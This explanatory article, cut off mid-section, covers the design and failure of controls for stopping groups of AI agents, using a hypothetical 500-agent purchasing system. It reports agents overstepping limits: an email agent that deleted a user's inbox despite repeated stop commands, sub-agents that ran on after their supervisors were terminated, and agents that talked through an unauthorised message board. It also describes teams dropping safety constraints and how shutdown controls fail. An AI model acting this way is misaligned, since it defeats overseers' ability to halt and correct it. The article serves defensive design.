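# Human intervention in groups of AI agents: how it can be designed and where it fails

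## What is intervention in a group of AI agents, and why is it harder than stopping one?

Intervention in a group of AI agents means a change that someone makes from outside, while the agents are running, to prevent or limit harm. The change may be as small as refusing one payment or as large as shutting down every agent at once. Companies now give agents access to e-mail, databases and payment systems, and some run many agents together. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of agent teams that serve several users, includes the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face among the serious harms from such groups.

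### Agents and what they share

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary use of a language model, because the loop lets the agent notice that one approach has failed and try another.

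A model by itself produces only output such as text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this output into actions, such as sending an e-mail or placing an order, and returns the outcome to the model. It can also block an action or hold it until a person agrees. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide by the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that files travel expenses. Its harness might require it to flag any item over a hundred dollars, or to submit nothing until the user confirms. Separately from the harness, the agent is limited by what it can access. Without access to the expense software, it can read a receipt but not file it.

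A group, or multi-agent system, is a set of running agents in which one can affect what another does or knows. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a Singapore government guide, lists three common arrangements: agents that work in sequence, each taking the previous one's output; a supervising agent that coordinates specialised agents; and a swarm, in which agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or instructs. The delegation tree is the record of which agent started or instructed which, with the responsible person at the top.

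Agents in a group divide the work, send one another messages, often in ordinary prose, and read and write the same files. Several agents may log in to an outside service with the same credentials, so the service's records show only the shared account, not which agent used it.

Agents can pick up an error from a shared file without receiving any message. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 model referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 told another agent to look it up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and stopped only when someone stepped in.

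### A purchasing system of 500 agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic put a single agent, Claude, in charge of an office vending machine. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, sold metal cubes below cost, and ended the month at a loss. Anyone who wanted to intervene would have had to stop only one agent.

Suppose instead that a retailer runs its purchasing with 500 agents. One orchestrator receives the season's plan and budget from the purchasing director and instructs nine team agents, one for each category of goods. These divide the work among 490 workers, about 54 to a team. Every agent takes 60 actions an hour, checking stock, requesting prices, placing orders or paying invoices. Together they take 30,000 actions an hour, or about eight a second. All the agents use the same stock file, and the workers on a team share an account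 with each supplier. The retailer governs every agent itself, which is the simplest of the three tiers Reid and colleagues use to classify such systems.

The retailer is hypothetical. Reid and colleagues, who consulted firms in several industries, found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding products, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel.

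### In the loop, on the loop, and limits set beforehand

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, like a director who has to approve every order above $10,000 before it goes out. A human on the loop watches agents that act without waiting for approval, and can step in. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in treating this as a difference in kind. The person in the loop is a necessary part of the process that produces the result, while the person on the loop is outside that process but can prevent, change or override the result.

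IMDA divides human involvement into four levels: a person approves every step, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes and may audit afterwards. One task can combine approval and supervision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Plan Mode lets the user approve the agent's whole plan before work starts and still interrupt the agent while it runs.

Some limits are set before any agent starts, whereas an intervention responds to what is happening now. The retailer can decide in advance which tools a worker has, how much it may spend, how long it runs, whom it may contact and whether it may start other agents. These agency controls work without anyone watching, but only against dangers that somebody foresaw. The same setting can be used in both ways. For example, a spending limit of $10,000 fixed in January is set beforehand, but cutting it to zero on a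 July afternoon, while orders are going out, is an intervention.

### The five steps of an intervention

Suppose a heatwave begins that July afternoon, and 40 workers, each buying for a different warehouse, order electric fans from the same supplier. The director intervenes in five steps.

1. Notice. She, or software that alerts her, has to pick out the fan orders from the 5,000 actions that the system takes in ten minutes.
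2. Decide. She has to judge whether to step in, and how widely: at one order, one worker, one team or the whole system.
3. Act. Her command has to reach the harnesses that can carry it out.
4. Check that it worked. She has to find out what the supplier is still receiving, and not only what her own control panel displays.
5. Restore. She cancels the surplus orders, corrects the stock file and restarts the agents with up-to-date instructions.

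Where the director intervenes matters as much as whether she does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that an intervention at the wrong decision is either wasted, because the system reverts, or destructive, because sub-agents further down continue to act on assumptions that no longer hold. If she cancels a worker's order but leaves the team agent's instruction in place, the worker may order again. If she withdraws the instruction but the workers booking lorries for the fans aren't informed, they will carry on booking.

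Every later question about intervention concerns one or more of these steps. The number of agents a person can oversee affects noticing and deciding. Whether agents obey an order to stop affects acting and checking. The law on who may order a shutdown affects deciding, and the question of who is responsible for the surplus fans comes up while the retailer is restoring its business.

### Why a group is harder to stop

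When the director pauses one worker, 499 agents are still running, and some of them may be finishing the job she wanted to halt. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. Five of them have a control that holds an action until a person approves it, but in all five the pause held only its own branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead before the person had decided. In the retailer's case, a fan order could be awaiting the director's approval while another worker pays the supplier's deposit. Khan wrote the test programs to expose the fault, and it did not appear on a benchmark of more ordinary tasks because the models took such actions one at a time. The fault is still a good reason to make checking a separate step.

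If agents can start other agents, the total will not stay at 500 for long. A team agent with a rush of work may start 20 more workers, and a list of agents made at noon is then out of date by one o'clock. Reid and colleagues also describe cases in which someone terminates a supervising agent and its sub-agents keep running, unseen and with nobody in charge of them. If the director shuts down the team agent for garden and household goods, its 54 workers may keep placing orders under their last instruction.

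Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Each of the 40 fan orders comes to $8,000, which is below the approval limit and reasonable for a warehouse facing a hot week. Together they commit the retailer to $320,000 of fans, more than its budget for the season. No worker has made a mistake, so there is no faulty agent to find and stop. Reid and colleagues call harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions "diffuse causation", and they argue that it can be attributed only to the participating agents together.

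A cascade, by contrast, begins with an error. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and the agents downstream reorder too much or too little. The director could find and stop the agent at fault, but the wrong figure would remain in the stock file for the others to use.

Finally, the explanation for an action may be spread across many logs. To learn why the fans were on order, the director needs 42 of them: the orchestrator's record of the budget, the team agent's record of how it divided the work, and the records of 40 workers. The supplier's records don't show which worker placed an order, because workers on a team share an account. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in its own products, where the user can no longer follow the work as one thread of actions once Claude hands parts of a task to sub-agents.

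### Why testing each agent separately is not enough

Recent evidence suggests that testing every agent thoroughly before use would not establish that the retailer's group is safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could meet both.

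Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. When its agents worked in teams, the programs they built caught an average of 59 percentage points or so less of the sepsis cases than the programs built by a single agent. On a second task, which was to build a news recommender that balanced page views against misinformation, the teams scored only 3 points lower on safety. A small gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap on another.

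Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, less often discovered that it missed patients, and were less likely to try to fix the problem when they did. Statistically, these three behaviours account for 84 percent of the average gap. However, another Claude model classified the behaviours, and its instructions included each run's outcome. On the recommender task, the explanation held consistently for only one model. The scores also measure a choice between two stated goals, not disobedience.

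An earlier study with several of the same researchers, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap across 12 tasks. Its transcripts suggest that the gap came from dividing the work, because sub-agents dropped constraints that the manager had not written into their part of the job. The gap does not always appear. On the sepsis task, it almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Srinivasan and colleagues later used that task with teams organised differently and measured gaps of 35 points or more with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but almost none with Sonnet 4.6. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in two OpenAI models, but this is weak reassurance because one scored low on ethics even when it worked alone and the other followed the teamwork instructions poorly.

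*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system once they can send each other numbers. For example, suppose one agent only sends out numbers, and another waits for a number from a fellow agent and then runs the program with that number. Neither ever runs a dangerous program alone, but the second may run one if the first sends it that program's number. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common.

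*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore advises organisations that deploy agents to test for behaviour that emerges when the agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. Reid and colleagues add that such failures often take time to emerge and spread, so the retailer would have to run its agents together for many rounds of orders in a controlled copy of the purchasing system.

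## What can be done to a single agent, short of and including shutdown?

Shutting an agent down is the most drastic way to limit it. A person can also ask to approve its next action, slow it down or take away one of its tools, and may be able to reverse some of what it has done. For example, one of the retailer's 490 workers buys fans for a single warehouse and takes about one action a minute. The effect of a command to this worker depends largely on which part of the system carries it out.

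The prompt is the text that the model reads, including its instructions. A command in the prompt works only if the model's next output follows it. The harness can refuse an action regardless of what the model outputs. Agents' calls to outside tools pass through a server called a tool gateway, which can refuse a call even if one agent's harness is faulty. The identity system issues and withdraws the credentials the worker uses to log in to a supplier. The operating system runs the harness as a program and can end it. The network determines which other machines the worker can reach.

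Controls further from the model depend less on its behaviour but are less selective. A firewall can cut the worker off from a supplier, but it usually can't block orders while allowing price requests, because both go to the same address.

### Ten options, from approval to rollback

The table runs roughly from the mildest option to the most severe and assumes that each control works as designed.

| Option | Where it takes hold | How fast it works | Can someone undo it? | What it leaves running |
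|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Harness or tool gateway | Before the action happens | Yes, by approving | Any action the rule does not cover |
| Correct or redirect | Prompt | When the model next reads its messages | Partly, with another message | Everything |
| Slow down | Harness or tool gateway | From the next action | Yes | Everything, at a lower rate |
| Cap spending | Tool gateway or payment provider | From the next payment or order | Yes | Earlier payments and all free actions |
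| Remove a tool | Harness or tool gateway | From the next call | Yes | Calls under way and all other tools |
| Revoke credentials | Identity system | At the next check of the credential | Yes, with new credentials | The agent, and work that outside services have accepted |
| Pause with memory kept | Harness | Usually after the current step | Yes | Background programs, sub-agents and requests already sent |
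| Isolate from the network | Network | Almost at once | Yes | Programs on the isolated machine and work accepted elsewhere |
| Terminate | Operating system | Almost at once | Only by restarting, without any unsaved work | Separate programs, sub-agents and requests already sent |
| Roll back | Harness and each outside service | Seconds for a file, days for a refund | Sometimes, by repeating the work | Every effect that has no reverse |

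An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person approves or refuses it. Suppose the model outputs a call to the ordering tool for 600 fans at a total of $12,000. The total is above the $10,000 limit set in the harness's rule, so the harness stores the call and shows it to the purchasing director. If she approves, the harness carries out the stored call. If she refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model, which then plans its next step. The director should see the call itself rather than the model's description of it, and the harness should request approval again if any detail of the call changes.

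Such a rule needs something definite to compare. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, contrasts mouse clicks with direct commands to a program. A click means little by itself, although it may confirm a deletion. A direct command is often easier to log and inspect, but a single one can do more damage. The retailer can therefore gate a "place order" command more precisely than clicks on a supplier's website. Each gate also takes up a reviewer's attention, so the retailer cannot gate every action.

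Slowing the worker from 60 actions an hour to six gives the director ten times as long to review each action, but doesn't change what the worker buys. A spending cap limits the loss directly if it counts each order when the worker places it. If it counts only paid invoices, the worker can commit the retailer to several times the cap before the first bill arrives. Removing the ordering tool may achieve little if the worker also has a browser and a login to the supplier's website.

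Revoking the worker's credentials closes both routes to that supplier. But because the team shares an account, this would cut off every worker unless the retailer gave each one its own login. If the supplier's system checks credentials at every request, the worker's next order fails, but if it checks only at login, the worker can continue until the session ends. The retailer can limit that delay with a lease, a permission that expires after a short time unless the retailer renews it. The software engineering blog tianpan.co recommends checking permission at each action, so that an order the model sends after the director has cancelled fails when it reaches the tool.

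To pause the worker, the harness stops calling the model and saves the conversation, the plan and the working files. This preserves the evidence and lets the worker continue later. It also preserves any mistake in the plan, and the stock figures the worker read before the pause may be wrong when it resumes.

Cutting an agent off from the network often stops its planning too, because many agents reach their model over the network. Any program the worker has already started on its own machine keeps running. The retailer also needs to leave a connection open for its administrators, or they can't see or command the machine.

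Even terminating an agent can leave some of its work running. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its help page *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives one way to abort a task and a separate command for ending programs the agent started in the background. With OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), some interrupted tasks resume after a restart. This is useful after a power cut, but it means restarting the computer does not reliably cancel a task.

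### Why a typed instruction to stop is the weakest form

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an e-mail inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox, which was far larger, the agent began deleting messages without asking. The programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

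At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She ended the processes there herself, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

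Yue attributed the loss of her first instruction to compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a shorter version. The diagnosis is plausible but her own, and she did not claim to understand everything that had happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, and that she may have missed something.

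The stop messages probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw aborts a task when a message consists entirely of one of a fixed set of phrases. By default, the model receives any other message sent during a task as guidance, and only at the next break in its work. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue a plain "stop" was one of the fixed phrases. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). The version number matches the day after Willison published Yue's account, although the notes do not mention her. At least two of her three commands therefore seem to have reached the model as ordinary messages.

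The help page now lists all three of her phrases, but the match still has to be exact. If someone in a hurry types "Stop, that's the wrong inbox", the message goes to the model as a comment and doesn't abort the task.

A command sent this way reaches the model as text, alongside the e-mails, the earlier instructions and the agent's own plan. It takes effect only if the model reads it and its output complies. Experiments on shutdown have examined compliance separately. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote her rule into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but the model still has to follow it.

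Stronger controls were possible in Yue's case. She had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access to her mail. With that restriction, she would not have lost any messages even though the agent lost her instruction and her stop commands failed. A harness that held every deletion for her approval would also have protected them.

### Hard stops, safe stops and a payment already sent

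A hard stop ends the agent immediately, whatever it was doing, while a safe stop first brings the work into a state where it will do no further harm. Suppose the worker instructs the bank to pay a supplier $8,000, and the director terminates the worker ten seconds later. The bank will still make the payment because it has a valid instruction from the retailer's account. Somebody has to reach the bank before the payment goes through or ask the supplier for a refund.

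A stop button may therefore mislead the user. tianpan.co argues that the screen should list what the agent has already done, what is still under way and what the user can reverse, rather than just show the word "stopped". To produce that list, the harness has to write each action to a permanent record before sending it, and add the outcome afterwards. The agent's notes are a poor substitute because they may vanish when the program ends and may be wrong about what the bank did.

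In some products, the stop button only sends a request. When a user of the workplace messaging service Slack clicks to stop an agent, Slack notifies the software that runs the agent. Slack's developer page *agent_session_stopped* explains that this software must then stop the work, clean up and update the status on the screen, which does not change by itself. If the developer has not written code to handle the request, the click does not stop the work.

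A hard stop can also cause an agent to repeat an action. If the director terminates the worker after it has sent the payment but before the harness has recorded the outcome, the restarted worker may find the invoice still marked unpaid and pay it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, lists such duplicates among the most serious failures of recovery, because the payment is outside the agent's control. A common precaution is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank can reject a second request with the same number.

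In a safe stop, the harness accepts no new actions, lets the current one finish or cancels it, and records the result before the program ends. This suits a worker that has bought too many fans, because running for another minute does little harm. A safe stop is too slow for a worker that is sending customers' bank details to a stranger, because preventing the next message matters more than avoiding a half-finished task. The harness should carry out the closing steps itself, since the model may be causing the problem. The retailer can also combine a safe stop with a forced one by setting a time limit, after which the operating system ends the program.

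### Staged actions, cancellation windows and compensation

An action is easiest to stop before it takes effect outside the system. With staging, the agent prepares an e-mail or an order, but the harness releases it only after a further check. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) describes a system that treats all the actions in a task as one unit. It keeps changes to local files reversible, holds back effects on the outside world, and examines the whole sequence before releasing anything. In the paper's tests, the system reduced failures involving irreversible effects without reducing the completion of harmless tasks, and it added modest delay and approval work. Staging is harder when one step depends on the real result of another. For example, the worker can't book a lorry for the fans until the supplier has confirmed a delivery date.

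A cancellation window lets an action go out but delays when it becomes final. The retailer might hold outgoing e-mail for five minutes, schedule payments for the next morning, or choose suppliers that accept free cancellation for a day. The window has to be long enough for somebody to notice a problem. A person could plausibly look through the 30 or so actions that the worker takes in half an hour, but not the 15,000 that the whole system takes in the same time.

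Once an action is final, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts the saga, a method from database research that divides a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo it. If the worker has ordered fans, paid a deposit and booked a lorry, the harness compensates for these steps in reverse order by cancelling the lorry, reclaiming the deposit and then cancelling the order.

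Sources differ on who should write the compensating actions. In SagaLLM, a 2025 system that *POLAR* (2026) describes, a language model generates them while the workflow is being built. According to tianpan.co, the person who connects a tool should write its undo action in advance, because a model with fifty tools cannot know how to reverse each one. The second approach seems safer for payments and contracts, where a refund depends on terms the model may never have seen. It takes more work, however, and even an undo action written in advance can fail.

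Compensation rarely restores the previous state exactly. The supplier may charge for the cancelled order, and other agents may have already acted on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others. If another worker has already promised the fans to a shop, cancelling the order leaves that shop without stock.

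Rolling back an agent does not undo its actions in the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context from the changes it has made outside. The harness can restore the worker's memory to its state at noon, but an order the worker placed at one o'clock still stands. The worker then has no record of that order and may place it again, so the harness needs a list of outside actions that survives the rollback.

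The order of the steps also matters. If the retailer revokes the worker's credentials first, the worker can no longer cancel its orders, and somebody needs a separate login to make the repairs. Research offers little guidance here. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* classified provide any rollback mechanism, and none tested whether a system could reverse a tool's outside effects after the agent's permission had lapsed.

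Some acts can't be undone. If the worker discloses a password, the retailer can make it useless by changing it. But if the worker discloses a customer's medical details or the price that a rival supplier offered in confidence, the recipient still knows them after the worker has been shut down. Similarly, the sender of a message can follow it with a correction, but can't count on recalling it before someone reads it. For such acts, the only effective intervention comes beforehand. The five-plane architecture therefore sorts actions in advance by how far the system can compensate for them, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't compensate for.

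Tools often don't provide the information this sorting requires. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets a tool's description include hints that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these hints do not directly indicate whether a reverse action exists, who may use it, what it costs or how long it remains available. A harness that relies on them can detect that a tool deletes files, but not whether the files stay in a recycling bin for 30 days. The standard also warns against relying on hints from untrusted sources.

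### What deployed products offer

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on products, covering 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Another four (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously without any documented stop option. The published summary does not assign the remaining six to either group.

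Three tools for programmers ask for the user's approval before sensitive operations, such as editing a file or running a command, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode" that lets the user follow critical actions live. But once Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent has been given a task, the user can't easily intervene until it finishes.

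On business platforms, people exercise much of their control before the agent starts. Six of the products can start work when an e-mail arrives or a database changes, with nobody involved while the task runs. HubSpot Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Problems may also be hard to notice, because 12 of the 30 products either provide no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit.

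These figures describe what is documented. Staufer and colleagues used public information and tried some demonstrations, but they did not test whether the stop functions worked, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Some products may have a stop function that isn't documented, and documented ones may fail, as the approval controls did in Khan's tests when parallel actions went ahead. Some products have also changed since. OpenClaw, for example, has extended its list of stop phrases.

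The index also found that some business platforms offer no way to stop a single agent, so the customer can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the retailer would have to stop all 500 agents to prevent one worker from buying more fans.

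## How can a stop reach every agent in a group?

If the retailer's platform can only stop all 500 agents at once, the purchasing director has to choose between leaving one faulty agent running and halting all purchasing. Better tools can also stop just one branch of the delegation tree, or just the agents that use one login or one shared file. Agents that nobody has listed are harder to reach, because an order passed down from the orchestrator misses them. Letting a permission expire or cutting the connection to the model can stop them, provided that no agent can work without that permission or connection.

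There is often no single machine to switch off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that very powerful AI systems run across multiple computers. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that engineers spread software out deliberately because they regard a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and that they even plan for someone cutting a machine's power. Suppose the retailer's agents run on ten servers. If one server fails, the platform may restart its 50 agents on the other nine, and it may do the same if the director switches that server off deliberately.

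### Six scopes

The table compares six scopes, using the retailer as the example.

| Scope | What it catches | What it misses | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | A worker with a faulty plan | Its sub-agents, and agents that have already used its output | Buying for one warehouse |
| One branch of the delegation tree | A team agent and its 54 or so workers | Agents missing from the tree, and other teams that rely on the branch's work | One category of goods |
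| A shared channel or store | Every agent that uses it, listed or not | What the agents have already read, and any other channel they share | All nine teams, if it is the stock file |
| All holders of a credential | Every agent that logs in with it | Sessions already open, and agents with another login | People and programs that use the same login |
| All copies of a model | Every agent that runs on that model through the retailer's account | Agents on other models, and copies that other organisations run | Any other service the retailer has built on that model |
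| The whole system | Every agent on the retailer's platform | Orders that suppliers have accepted, and agents running elsewhere | All purchasing |

Products tend to offer only some of these. Nomotic's *Interrupt Authority*, the documentation for a commercial control system, lists four scopes for a stop: one action, one agent, one workflow with all its actions, and everything. These scopes follow the structure of the work and don't include a shared file or a login, so a customer who wanted to stop agents that way would need to use the file system or the identity system.

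Revoking the team's login to the fan supplier would be a good way for the director to stop the 40 fan orders. The workers on a team share one account with each supplier, so this blocks all 40 orders at once, and the team can still buy from other suppliers. It is quicker than finding 40 workers among 490 and less disruptive than stopping the whole team. However, the workers still have the instruction to stock up for the heatwave and may look for another fan supplier, so the director has to withdraw that instruction as well.

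Cutting a shared channel makes sense when the danger is in what the agents pass to one another. If somebody enters a wrong stock figure, the retailer can make the stock file read-only or block access to it. Making it read-only prevents further bad entries, but the agents can still read the wrong figure. Blocking access prevents both, but halts every worker that needs a stock level. Neither measure affects agents that have already read the figure. The retailer may also not know about every channel the agents use. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to an investigation cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*.

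Stopping all copies of a model is useful if the fault is in the model, since every agent running on it may make the same mistake. But replacing it with another model may not solve the problem. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The retailer can stop only the copies it uses. An opinion article in Gulf News warns that a provider's control over its own service does not automatically cover versions others operate independently, and argues that any promise of a shutdown should explain such limits.

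### Passing the order down the delegation tree

The retailer can stop a whole branch, or the whole tree, with recursive shutdown, in which each agent's harness passes the stop order to the agents below it. Reid and colleagues recommend this as a core capability of any orchestrator. In the retailer's system, it could work as follows.

1. The director sends the order to the orchestrator's harness, which stops calling the model and refuses to start any more agents.
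2. The harness forwards the order to the harnesses of the nine team agents.
3. Each team agent's harness stops calling its own model and forwards the order to its workers.
4. Each worker's harness finishes or cancels the current action, reports the result and shuts down.
5. Each team agent's harness shuts down once all its workers have reported. The orchestrator's harness shuts down last.

The supervisors shut down last so that they can report any worker that has not answered. The stop order should take seconds to arrive because there are only two levels below the orchestrator.

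The method fails if an agent that should pass the order on isn't running. Suppose the team agent for garden and household goods crashed at noon. When the director gives the order at 3:00 pm, it reaches eight teams, but nothing passes it on to the 54 workers in the ninth. These orphaned sub-agents keep running. The orchestrator's harness should therefore wait only a fixed time for each reply and then tell the director which team it couldn't reach. If the orchestrator has crashed, the order doesn't reach any team.

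An orchestrator can also be running but faulty. If its model writes the stop messages, it may leave out a team or word the order so loosely that workers treat it as advice. Shen and colleagues found that managing agents left constraints out of ordinary instructions, so there is little reason to trust them to relay a stop order. The harness can forward a fixed command without involving the model, but that doesn't help if the harness is faulty too.

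A safer design keeps the delegation tree in a separate service that can command every harness directly. The platform adds an entry to the tree whenever it starts an agent, so the tree doesn't depend on the agents' reports about one another. The director can then stop the 54 orphaned workers even though their team agent is gone. The service still can't command an agent that someone started outside the platform, for example from a programmer's laptop.

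### Freezing new starts before counting

Agents may start new agents while the director is trying to stop the existing ones. If a team agent starts 20 workers while she is listing the agents to stop, she could stop every agent on the list and still leave those 20 running, and they might start more.

To stop every agent, the platform first refuses all requests to start new ones and waits for any start already under way to finish. It then lists the running programs, preferably using data from the operating system or the cloud provider, and compares the list with the delegation tree. A running program missing from the tree may be an unrecorded agent. After the shutdown, the platform lists the running programs again to confirm that no agents are left.

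The freeze has to cover every way an agent can start, including requests from other agents, timers, incoming e-mails and the platform's feature for restarting programs that crash. If the retailer forgets that feature, the platform may treat each stopped worker as a crash and replace it. An unnecessary freeze does little harm, because the existing agents carry on and only new work has to wait.

A cap limits the damage before anyone intervenes. Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform cap how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call outside services and how much computing power they use. With a cap of 550 agents, the retailer would never have to stop more than 550 on its own platform, however fast they tried to multiply.

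A cap on a whole team's spending can also catch harm that no limit on individual agents would. With a team limit of $100,000 a day for fans, the gateway would accept the first 12 of the $8,000 orders and refuse the other 28. However, the cap doesn't distinguish good orders from bad ones, so the first 12 warehouses to order would get their fans even if others needed them more.

### Leases, and the actions they still allow

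An order to stop has to arrive before it can work, whereas a lease runs out by itself. Suppose the retailer's tool gateway accepts calls only from agents with a valid lease, and a renewal service issues leases that last five minutes. At 3:00 pm the director tells the service to issue no new leases and renew none of the old ones. An agent that renewed a moment earlier can go on starting actions until 3:05. Each agent takes one action a minute, so the most that the group can still do is:

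500 agents × 1 action per minute × 5 minutes = 2,500 actions

The average case is better. If agents renew only when their leases run out, and the renewals are spread evenly over time, each agent has an average of two and a half minutes left. The group then takes about 1,250 more actions before it stops.

The expiry prevents new actions but does not interrupt one already under way. If a worker starts an eight-minute transfer of product data at 3:04, the transfer ends at 3:12. All the agents will therefore stop within five minutes plus the length of the longest action. The retailer can shorten that wait by dividing long actions into parts or by making them interruptible. In Nomotic's system, programmers must write each long-running action so that it checks whether someone has interrupted it.

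The same deadline applies to agents that nobody listed. The 54 orphaned workers and any agent that somebody started without recording it need valid leases before the gateway will accept their orders. This fails unless agents can reach the tools only through the gateway. A worker with a supplier's password and an open internet connection can place orders without a lease.

Even so, 2,500 actions can do a lot of harm. If one in ten is an $8,000 order, they commit the retailer to $2 million. Leases are therefore better as a backstop to a direct stop command than as the only measure. Suppose the command stops 480 agents within ten seconds and misses 20. The 480 take about 80 actions in that time, and the other 20 take at most 100 before their leases expire, for a total of about 180 instead of 2,500.

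Reid and colleagues recommend a simpler variant of the lease, a fixed time limit after which an agent shuts down even if its supervisor is gone. This doesn't need a renewal service, but the limit has to be long enough for the agent to finish its job. If the retailer gives each worker two hours, a team of 54 orphaned workers could take up to 6,480 actions before the last one stops.

### When the renewal service fails

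A lease also stops healthy agents if the renewal service breaks down, because they can't renew their permission. To allow for brief outages, an agent can start trying to renew halfway through its lease and keep trying if it gets no answer. The table assumes that all 500 agents do this.

| Length of lease | Most actions after a stop | Renewals per hour | Longest outage that stops no agent | Outage that stops every agent |
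|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | 60,000 | 30 seconds | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 2,500 | 12,000 | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 15,000 | 2,000 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |

With one-minute leases, the agents would send two renewals for every action they take, and a one-minute fault would halt all purchasing. With 30-minute leases, the retailer would hardly notice a short outage, but the agents could take 15,000 actions after the director ordered them to stop. Renewing early also increases the number of actions after a stop, because the agents have more time left on their leases when the order comes. With five-minute leases, it raises the average from 1,250 to 1,875.

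The retailer could run several copies of the renewal service so that the others take over if one fails. The order to stop must then reach every copy, or agents can still renew with one that has not received it. The retailer could instead let agents carry on when the service does not answer. This avoids outages, but a broken connection would then leave the agents running with no way for the director to stop them, which is what the lease is meant to prevent.

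A better compromise is to distinguish between a refusal and no answer. If the service refuses a renewal, the gateway blocks the agent without waiting for the lease to run out. If the lease expires because the service has not answered, the gateway lets the agent read data but not place orders or make payments. Meanwhile, the harness can carry out a safe stop. The length of a lease can also depend on the permission, perhaps one minute for payments and 30 minutes for looking up stock levels. A short outage would then interrupt payments but leave most of the work running.

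### Cutting agents off from their model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents in a blog post on 20 August 2026. The advice is interim and will be replaced by formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The agency wrote it after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised or intended.

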